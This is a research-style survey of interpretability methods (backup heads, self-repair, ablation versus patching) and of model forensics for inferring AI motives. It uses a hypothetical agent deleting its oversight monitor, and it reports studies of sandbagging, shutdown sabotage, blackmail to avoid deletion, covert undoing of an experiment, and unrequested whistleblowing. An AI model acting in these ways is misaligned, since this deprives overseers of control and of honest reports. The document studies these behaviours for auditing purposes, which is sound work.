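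The team suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

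Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single heads, several model families and ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measure self-repair as the gap between what a head contributed directly and what the model lost without it. If a head added 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, because removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what is left.

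Activations and gradients, like ablation, can miss a preempted backup, which stays idle until the main component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly idle backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built only from those three measurements in the intact model can distinguish them.

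Their method measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In their runs on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. When they ranked the other 141 heads, a documented backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94.1% of the time (chance is 50%). The best score computed on the intact model alone, a version of AtP*, reached 66.5%. The change in AtP* between the model with name movers and the model without them reached 93.8%, so comparing the two states matters much more than the choice of estimator.

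Gong and colleagues also tested their method on induction heads in eight other models. In all eight, adding the heads the method chose made the circuit more complete than adding random heads did. The chosen heads did better than each model's next-strongest induction heads, a tougher comparison, in only five. Across 12 tests of how well a head's score predicted the repair it carried out, the average rank correlation was just 0.12. There is excellent evidence for backups in GPT-2's name circuit, but still only weak evidence that this method finds them everywhere.

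### Backups and counterweights

The repair might not involve any backup. A later component may have been working against the main one all along, so that removing the main component also removes the opposition to it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds in one of these two ways:

| Later component | Its share, head present | Output | Its share, head removed | Output | Loss |
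|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Rushing and Nanda's measure gives a self-repair of 0.7 in both rows. In the backup row, ablation is misleading because the head supplied the whole output, yet removing it lowers the output by only 0.3. In the counterweight row, 0.3 is the entire output, so ablation correctly shows how much the output depends on the head. Decomposing the original run distinguishes the two cases, since it assigns the later component 0 in the backup row and −0.7 in the counterweight row.

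In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers lowered these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it takes on the opposite statement, instead of deleting the neurons. At each step, they measured what later components contributed.

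A backup that waits for a failure should do nothing at first and then switch on. Instead, the contributions changed along straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (opposite). The constant "own" is the later component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is fixed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero. The slope was negative in 52, so these contributed more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

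This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. It may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by a different amount on every prompt. But the main experiments cover one task and one token, and the researchers picked the later components for their links to words about truth and falsity.

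A component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the original run. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backup heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterward. These heads already helped in the original run and helped more as more name movers were removed, so they were partly joint causes and partly backups.

### Differences and levels

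Patching and ablation can disagree even when no component responds to any other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a model whose score is a sum of separate contributions, called carriers. The sign of the score determines which of two decisions the model makes. Patching a carrier changes the score by the difference between the carrier's values in the two runs, while deleting it changes the score by the carrier's value in a single run.

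Let the score be −2 plus two carriers, each of which is 3.5 in run A and 0.5 in run B.

| Operation | Score in run A | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 5 | −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1 |
| Patch one carrier from the other run | −2 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 2 | −2 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| Delete one carrier | −2 + 3.5 = 1.5 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |
| Delete both carriers | −2 | −2 |

Patching one carrier from A into B flips the decision, but deleting one carrier doesn't flip the decision in either A or B. Patching alone would therefore suggest that each carrier is decisive, while deletion alone would suggest that each is dispensable. The deletion result looks like self-repair, even though no repair has occurred.

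Khemais concludes that ablation understates importance in such cases. That is true of the decisions but less so of the scores, since deleting a carrier from run A lowers the score by 3.5, more than the 3 that patching transfers. The carrier looks unimportant only if we record just the yes-or-no decision, or delete it in run B, where its level is low. Deletion can just as easily detect a component that patching can't, such as component c in the toy network.

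Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values in a list of pairs. A marker showed whether the given key was the real one or a substitute that the network had to decode first. In one network, patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped 85% of answers. Ablating the same component through its weights left 57% of answers correct. Nearly all the wrong answers came from treating a substitute as the real key, so the ablation had damaged the decoding but not the lookup.

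### The hiker and the boulder

Causes that cancel out create a different problem, because dependence isn't always transitive, as in the story of Enemy's alarm clock. Mueller uses another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

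Let b be 1 if the boulder rolls and d be 1 if the hiker ducks, with d = b, and let survival be

s = 1 − b + d

When the boulder rolls and the hiker ducks, s = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the boulder rolls and the hiker doesn't duck, s drops to 0, so survival depends on ducking. If the boulder never rolls, the hiker doesn't duck and s is still 1, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The boulder has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect, through ducking, of +1, so its total effect is 0.

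The first-layer head whose output later heads erase is a similar case. It affects the later heads, and they affect the model's output, but much of its total effect disappears. Mueller therefore advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects.

If A causes B and B causes C, A sometimes does cause C. According to a result of Halpern's that Mueller cites, it is enough that A can put B into every state B can take, and that every path from A to C goes through B. Neither condition is likely to hold for a single neuron or head, since many other components influence B and the residual stream carries information around it. All paths would go through B if B were the whole residual stream after a layer, but that is too large to interpret.

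Mueller's example from a real model is a feature in Pythia 70M for "the next item in a sequence". The original circuit combined two mechanisms, one that copies items from earlier in the text and one that moves to the next number. The feature's origins became visible only when the search targeted the feature itself. Besides the chain from single numbers to increasing sequences, that search found a chain that began with features for all commas and continued with features for commas inside lists of numbers.

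The steps missing from the original circuit are only weak evidence that causes cancel out as they do in the hiker example. The early features may each have had a small effect because many of them contribute to the same result. It is also impractical to keep every local cause. The new search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the way the model counts.

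### Are redundant causes rare?

Mueller also argues that counterfactual methods systematically miss redundant causes. If either of two neurons alone can push a third close to its maximum, removing just one changes little, and an analyst may discard both. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds more often.

One reply is that effects inside networks are usually additive, so most components make a measurable difference by themselves, even when others do similar work. Mueller accepted this in 2024 and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup heads were already known. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that if later components compensate for 70% of a loss, the remaining 30% is often still large enough to notice.

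Later evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, which favors the reply. But their OR gates, where removing one connection does little, are close to what Mueller was looking for, at least in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Additivity seems to be a good default assumption for a whole circuit, but it is unreliable for any particular head.

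### Finding the causes that single ablations miss

One remedy is to patch in both directions, which only doubles the work. This finds causes that operate at the same time, such as a and b in the toy network. It doesn't find idle backups, even though people often describe backup heads as OR gates. Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run, where an idle backup's activation contains nothing useful.

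Removing components in sets finds these causes, but there are many sets to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of these tests by holding the first part of the set fixed and testing one more head at a time. The table shows how the two remedies classify a second component, using the toy network's OR gate and the backup and counterweight from the earlier example.

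| Second component | Loss when removed alone | Gain from denoising it | Loss when removed after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cause in an OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle backup | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Counterweight | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns together separate all four, though no single column does. The last column requires the analyst to know what to remove first, and a poor choice makes the result much worse. When Gong and colleagues started by removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage, their ranking of the backups fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

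Removing a larger set of components can also reverse the effect of removing a smaller one. In one of Khemais's networks, removing a single head made the network decode keys that didn't need decoding on 93% of the relevant inputs. When the MLP in the same layer was removed too, the network instead took substitutes literally 97.7% of the time. An analyst who had tested only one of these sets would have reported the wrong default behavior for the other.

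Testing a model on varied inputs can also distinguish causes that look redundant. Mueller gives an example in which one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model name countries. The neurons might appear interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but questions about other subjects would show that they do different jobs.

The third remedy is to remove the main component while holding its backups at their values from the original run, as the Halpern–Pearl test does with Billy's rock. This measures what the name movers did in the original run, not how well the model performs without them. McGrath and colleagues asked whether, in the Hydra effect, credit should go to the layer that acted or to the layers that would have compensated. Holding the backups fixed gives the credit to the layer that acted.

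Gong and colleagues ran this test on the name task. Removing the name movers had reduced the logit difference by 0.28. Holding the eight documented backups at their original outputs lowered it by a further 0.57, tripling the total drop to about 0.85. Holding the eight heads chosen by their own method instead lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Even then, more than half of the original 2.57 remained, so other components must also have been helping the model choose the right name.

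## What is an auditor asking for when asking for a model's reasons?

Auditors usually have to explain more than a choice between two names. Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to speed up a slow program. One of the program's modules records the agent's commands and sends them to a human overseer. The agent deletes the module, runs the tests and reports that the program is 20% faster.

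An auditor who asks why the agent did this could mean any of five questions:

1. *What was active and used in this run?* Perhaps the agent read a comment that called the module "temporary", or noticed that the module slowed down every command. This is a question about production, and its answer helps the company choose a fix. If the comment led to the deletion, someone can correct the comment.
2. *Would the agent have acted otherwise had it believed something else?* If it would have kept the module on learning that the company still needed it, the deletion depended on a false belief. This matters for judging intent.
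3. *Why this action rather than an available harmless one?* Suppose a slow database query was costing far more time than the module. If the agent never found the query, its choice reveals little. If it found the query and deleted the module instead, a wish for speed doesn't explain the choice. This also bears on intent, and on the fix when no harmless option was available.
4. *Would the same motive act in other situations?* The company needs to predict the agent's conduct before using it on other projects.
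5. *What in training made it so?* The answer tells the developer what to change when retraining the model.

A company that answers the wrong question can easily choose the wrong safeguard. If the agent misread a comment, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them is probably enough. But an agent trying to escape oversight might get around the filter by emptying the file instead of deleting it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents they tested in simulated workplaces: a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead.

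### Having a reason and acting for it

Deleting the module made the program faster and also ended the monitoring, so the agent may have had two reasons to do it. In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action without acting for that reason. In his account, a reason consists of a desire and a belief that the action would satisfy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make the trip reasonable, but he went only for the haircut. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains Davidson's general point that someone may have a good reason for doing something, yet do it for a different reason. Davidson concluded that the reason for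 which someone acts must also cause the action.

A remark about the monitor in the agent's written reasoning therefore shows the auditor at most that the agent had a reason to delete the monitor. The same is true of an internal feature that is active when the text concerns surveillance.

Some philosophers who deny that reasons are causes use counterfactuals to pick out the real reason. Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then health was her reason. An auditor can try the same thing by editing the module so that it costs no time, or so that it no longer monitors the agent. The table shows what an agent that always acts on its motives would do:

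| What moves the agent | Slow, monitors | Slow, doesn't monitor | Fast, monitors | Fast, doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Escaping oversight only | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes | Keeps |
| Either is enough | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |
| Both needed | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The original run, in the first column, fits every row. The other columns distinguish the rows but don't fully settle Davidson's question, because when either motive is enough on its own, both may have operated in the original run, or only one may have. That difference matters more for judging what the agent did than for predicting what it will do, since in both cases it would delete a monitor that caused no delay.

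A reason can cause an action without being the reason the person acted. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that letting go would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve the climber that his grip loosens and the man falls. They caused the fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

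A language model could easily produce such a chain. Suppose the agent writes several paragraphs about how it might avoid the monitor, then decides to leave it alone. Later it writes a command listing unneeded files to delete, and an induction head copies the monitor's filename into the list because the name has appeared so often. The earlier reasoning caused the deletion, and patching the activations from that passage would show a large effect, but the agent did not delete the file in order to escape oversight.

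One proposed solution requires the action to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would not have moved differently if the rope had been stickier, whereas someone who meant to let go would have adjusted. Harry Frankfurt instead requires the agent to guide the action while it is happening. Both solutions suggest useful tests, such as renaming the module or making the first delete command fail. An agent trying to remove the module should find the new name or try another command, while an agent that made a copying slip should not. An auditor can detect many causal chains of the wrong kind without a full definition of the right kind, which Davidson doubted anyone could give.

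In another of his examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise makes a herd of wild pigs trample the victim. The death doesn't follow his plan, so many people would deny that he killed the victim intentionally. This type of deviance matters less to an auditor, because if the agent had tried to disable the monitor through its settings and a crash had then destroyed the file, the attempt alone would be worrying enough.

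### What set the agent up to act this way

Tracing the run from the agent's first command to the deletion would still not explain why reading such a file leads this agent to delete it. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they make moving the mouse have that effect.

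In the agent's case, reading the module's file may have been the trigger. The structuring causes include the model's weights and the training that produced them. They can also include a standing instruction from the operator to put speed above everything else. The distinction is useful in practice because a company can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but changing the weights takes further training.

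Dretske uses the distinction between triggering and structuring causes to defend explaining behavior by what a mind represents. Biological events trigger a bodily movement, but facts about representation can be structuring causes of the behavior, so one explanation need not rule out the other. Similarly, "this activation raised the probability of the delete command" and "training rewarded fast programs" can both be true of the agent. The first describes a single step in one run, and the second helps explain why the network responds to such files as it does.

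Ablation and patching don't change how a model was trained, so they can't show which part of training was responsible for a behavior. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes a more direct test on OLMo 2, a family of open models in which a harmful behavior emerged during direct preference optimization. This stage of training uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the pairs by their suspected responsibility for the behavior. They then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped the accepted and rejected answers in them, and repeated the stage from the same starting point. To test whether the behavior depends on those pairs, they compared how often the retrained models and one trained on the original data responded harmfully to 120 new prompts.

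A training cause doesn't by itself identify a motive. Rewards for fast programs could teach the coding agent to remove slow files, or to avoid any check that might delay it. The two motives would lead to different behavior on a project where the monitor is fast.

### Knowing and wanting

Researchers have begun to use the term "model forensics" for investigating a model's worrying actions. The 2026 case for this work depends on distinguishing misalignment from mistakes. A bad action counts as misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

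This definition concerns knowledge and doesn't mention motive. The two can vary independently, as the deleted module shows:

| What moved the agent | It knew the company would object | It did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Making the program faster | Misalignment, a knowing shortcut | Mistake |
| Ending the monitoring | Misalignment, deliberate evasion | Mistake, with a worrying motive |

In the last cell, suppose the agent wants to work unobserved and wrongly believes the company has retired the module. Deleting the module is a mistake under the definition, but the same motive could lead the agent to do something much worse next time. In the cell above, the agent only misjudged which files it could remove. The company would be unwise to treat these two mistakes alike, so it needs to predict the agent's future conduct as well as judge its intent.

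Knowledge and motive also need different tests. To test for a preference for speed, the auditor can vary how much time the module takes and see whether the agent deletes it more often when it takes longer. That experiment reveals almost nothing about whether the agent thought the company would object. To learn that, the auditor needs to know what the agent had read and whether it hid the deletion. It also helps to ask the model whether the same act would be acceptable if another agent did it. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates worrying behavior in six test environments, found that one model took shortcuts because of a real disposition toward less effort, but could not firmly establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

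Adding "keep the monitoring module" to the instructions can show what the agent would do with a different belief, but not what it believed in the original run. If the agent then keeps the module, it may have made an honest mistake the first time, or it may have known that the company would object and be willing to disobey only when nobody has stated the rule. If it still deletes the module, a clear prohibition is not enough to stop it, but that doesn't prove it knew the first time that the company would object.

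Similarly, a model may be able to recognize a problem without having recognized it in a particular run. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder conceal a payment to himself from investors and never wrote that this was fraud. In a neighboring run, it identified the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. Lynch and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was capable of seeing the problem, but the second run can't establish that the model also saw it in the first run and ignored it.

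Concealment is usually better evidence, because an agent that thinks its action is permitted has little reason to plan a way to hide it. In another simulation, a research agent decided that open resistance would fail, secretly undid an experiment it had objected to, and left this out of its report. An omission from a report is weaker evidence without a plan to hide the action, because agents also leave things out to be brief.

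### Does a model have motives at all?

All of this assumes that "the agent wanted to escape oversight" is the sort of claim that can be true. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on humanlike misbehavior in AI makes such claims on too little evidence. They list four processes that can produce the same surface behavior. Applied to the deleted module, they are:

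- following unclear instructions, if "remove anything slow" seemed to cover the monitor;
- playing a role, if the files read like a story about a rebellious AI;
- a habit that training rewarded, such as finishing the task by whatever works;
- a real internal goal, such as avoiding oversight.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what harm this reliably causes, and why the model behaves that way. An auditor needs the third kind to make claims about intent, and getting it requires interventions and tests of other explanations. Without it, the auditor should report only that the agent deleted its monitor at a certain rate under certain conditions. This is a sensible rule for reports, and it need not delay a response, since Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence about behavior alone can justify closer monitoring and further investigation.

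The model may not even be unified enough to have a motive. One circuit might drive the deletion while another represents the act as wrong. Or the network might represent "the company needs this module" at the position where it reads the file, without that information reaching the position where it writes the command. It would then be hard to say whether the agent knew the company needed the module. One possible answer to the auditor's question about the run is that the information was active but not used, which doesn't clearly count as either "misalignment" or "mistake". Tools that read and change activations may be able to detect such a split.

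Context may also determine the agent's motive. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model starts without a particular set of beliefs, because its training text came from many people who disagreed. The model uses the context to narrow down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and continues the text as that author would. If so, a wish to escape oversight might belong to a character that the project's files happened to evoke, and disappear when the agent works on other files. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats robust dispositions to act as a key requirement for having beliefs and desires, and a motive this fragile would not meet it. The argument for context-dependent motives is weaker for today's agents, since developers train them to keep a consistent character, but an auditor has to test how consistent they are.

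One reply is to use a less demanding definition of a motive. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both defended interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behavior is well explained by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that people pass this test and apples don't, and argues that some of what language models do is also easier to explain this way than by the details of their machinery. Model forensics can use an even less demanding definition, in which a motive is any simple factor that helps explain a model's actions across many situations, even if no single circuit contains it. Role-play and trained habits can then count as motives if they carry over to other situations.

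Experiments can test this version, and researchers have already run a similar test for beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number could predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. In one setting, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The other two settings were games of Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden enemy, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and the model gave 16 responses per case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets.

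The number z, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly the model believes that the answer is yes. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability that the model takes the action, and α and β are constants for that type of decision. If α = 0 and β = 2, a belief of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of acting, and a belief of 0.8 gives about 94%. The simple formula is essential. With a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behavior whatsoever, and the "belief" would explain nothing. The same problem arises when analysts may map an algorithm onto a network in any way they like.

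Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly (chance is 50%) and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were also accurate for new ways of posing the decision and for a setting not used to fit the formula. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

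This is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful description of a capable model. It isn't yet evidence about motives, because the instructions told the models what to aim for or how to weigh the possible errors. The experiments also show why it is hard for auditors to find out what an agent believed at a given moment. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several copies that shared this reasoning, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully along the way. A fresh copy of the coding agent may therefore believe something different about the module than the copy that deleted it did.

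A similar test of motive would be to estimate how strongly the agent prefers to save effort, using tasks that involve no monitor, and then use that estimate to predict how often it deletes monitors that slow it down by different amounts. Attributing a motive to the agent is useful here only if this prediction is more accurate than one based on a list of narrow habits, such as "deletes files marked temporary".

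A successful test covers only the kinds of situation the auditor tried. A model trying to save effort and a model trying to escape oversight would act the same way when the monitor is slow, so the test needs cases where they would act differently, such as a monitor that takes a lot of work to remove but causes no delay. A motive that usually predicts behavior well may still not explain a particular act. For example, Larry nearly always goes to Gus for a haircut, but he may have gone last Tuesday for the cream soda.

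## What do experiments on the prompt and the written reasoning reveal about motives?

If a motive explains what a model did, changing the facts relevant to that motive should change how often the model does it. Investigators can test this without examining the network's internals. They usually begin by reading the model's written reasoning for hints about what it may have been responding to. They then change one feature of the situation, such as an instruction or the recipient of an email, run the model many times on each version, and compare how often it acts the same way. This resembles ablation, except that investigators remove a fact from the situation instead of a component from the network.

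*Model Incrimination* uses this protocol in all six of its test environments. It treats the written reasoning as a rich source of hypotheses but not as proof, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect what causes the model's behavior.

The number of runs limits what such a comparison can detect. Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, which tests prompt edits automatically, measures each edit over 30 responses. If the true rates are 65% and 55%, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a single comparison would usually miss the effect.

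### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was a government agency using the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

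The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, harm to investors and the lack of supervision over the workflow. The researchers edited the files to test each of these.

| Change to the situation | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Client tracks vehicles, not people (ethical content removed) | 35% |
| No sentence about an automated, rarely checked workflow | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
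| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The ethical content made the largest difference of any single factor, but the recipient also mattered. With the same files, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, 56% to a possible buyer of the company, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was protecting recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, and that public accountability was not its main concern.

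These findings would both make sense if the surveillance gives the model a reason to speak up and the recipient's stake affects whether this email seems the right place to do it. The recipient result is harder to interpret than the ethical one because changing the recipient changes more than who could lose money. An email to a landlord and a pitch to investors also have different customs about what belongs in them.

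The model's explanation of its motives depended on how the researchers asked for it. When it had to attach a note justifying each edit to the email, it cited investor protection in 100% of whistleblowing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When it had to rank its motives afterward, it most often put human rights first, which matches the experimental results better than the notes do.

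### Reasons that cover for each other

Singh and colleagues also changed the company's location in the prompt from Myanmar to Sweden. When they changed nothing else, whistleblowing fell only from 65% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. They then made the same change after removing several other reasons, both with and without a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself.

| Other reasons mostly removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
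|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the misrepresentation cue alone did not change the rate, changing the country alone lowered it by 5 points, and doing both lowered it by 15. This is the pattern of an OR gate, in which either input is enough, so an auditor who tested one factor at a time would probably have dismissed both. The country's effect was still unclear when most of the other motives were removed, and became clear only when the misrepresentation cue was removed too. This is a reason to distrust the simplest summary of the result, that the country matters once other motives are gone.

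Removing the ethical content cut the rate by 30 points, to 35%, even with every other reason present, so not all of the model's reasons were redundant in this way. The other reasons could still often produce the same behavior without the ethical content.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Editing a prompt rarely changes one factor as cleanly as setting a variable in an equation. In a variant of the funding email, the client monitored people whom the government planned to relocate to make way for infrastructure. The model blew the whistle in 62% of runs. Adding a general statement that everything was lawful lowered this to 33%, while citing particular statutes lowered it only to 46%.

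The larger drop, of 29 points, doesn't measure how much legal concerns originally contributed to the model's reporting, because the statement both removed a reason to report the problem and supplied a reason not to. A second model that graded the reasoning found that, with the statement included, legality drove the decision to stay silent in 43% of runs.

An edit can also leave in some of the content it was meant to remove. After the researchers changed the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles, human-rights reasons disappeared from the model's notes, but 26% of the notes still contained some other ethical reason. The 30-point estimate may therefore understate the effect of the ethical content.

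Singh and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. DeepSeek R1 read documentation warning that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would train the skill out of it. It underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it often took the warning as an instruction to fail. Edits meant to correct this interpretation lowered the rate to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for OpenAI's o3.

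Confusion is a good explanation of these results, especially since R1's reasoning shows it openly. But the edits also deleted a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, and moved the warning into text addressed to developers. They may have made deployment less prominent as well as clarifying the user's wishes. A stronger test would clarify the wishes but leave that sentence and the warning in place.

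### Resisting shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have kept them from finishing a simple task. Either a motive to survive or a motive to finish the task would explain the sabotage.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model requests math problems one at a time and must submit all the answers at the end. The third problem comes with a message that the next request will shut the model down, so complying means leaving the task unfinished. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately.

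| What the model learns about shutdown | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The 7% figure overstates resistance, because the strict definition includes saving results or trying to submit early. The change from 84% to 100% is only partly an effect of priorities, because the new instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems. They did so because the model had sometimes stopped without making a request, believing this was how to accept shutdown.

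The last row is the best evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, because a model with that wish would have just as much reason to resist after finishing the task. It doesn't rule out the wish, since a thousand compliant runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and other wordings gave worse results. The original researchers' clarified prompts left some resistance, and Google DeepMind found that those prompts worked less well in its environment too.

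A comment under the Google DeepMind post raises a more fundamental objection, that an explicit instruction can outweigh a motive without removing it. The model may still reason that staying on helps it achieve its goals, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that such reasoning might lead to. A member of the team replied that reasoning about this one task is enough to explain the results, so they aren't evidence of any general drive. The reply is right about what the experiment shows, but resistance for the sake of a task can be dangerous too, as the commenter argues, so an auditor who rules out a survival drive has not shown that the model is safe to interrupt.

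### Blackmail and the sentences that justify it

In the scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead.

Hopman and colleagues later studied blackmail by models facing deletion. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. This doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the instruction directs the model's attention to its own continuation and may have worked by bringing that motive out. The instruction also can't explain the 18% rate that remained without it.

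*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) edited models' reasoning instead of their instructions. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models. They cut each chain at every sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point.

Comparing the continuations with and without a sentence is hard because the model often makes the same point again after the sentence is removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls such sentences overdetermined. For example, when a model rewrites a sentence that expresses uncertainty, the new sentence usually expresses uncertainty too. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, then measured how far the distribution of final actions had shifted. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep it out.

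Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, the fewest of any category. Removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points for an evenly balanced choice between two actions. Sentences that formed a plan, such as proposing an email about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalizations and don't drive the blackmail.

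The way researchers edit the reasoning also affects the result. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail when they were handwritten or copied from other chains of thought. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. A weak effect from a handwritten sentence may therefore only show that the model ignored text that didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

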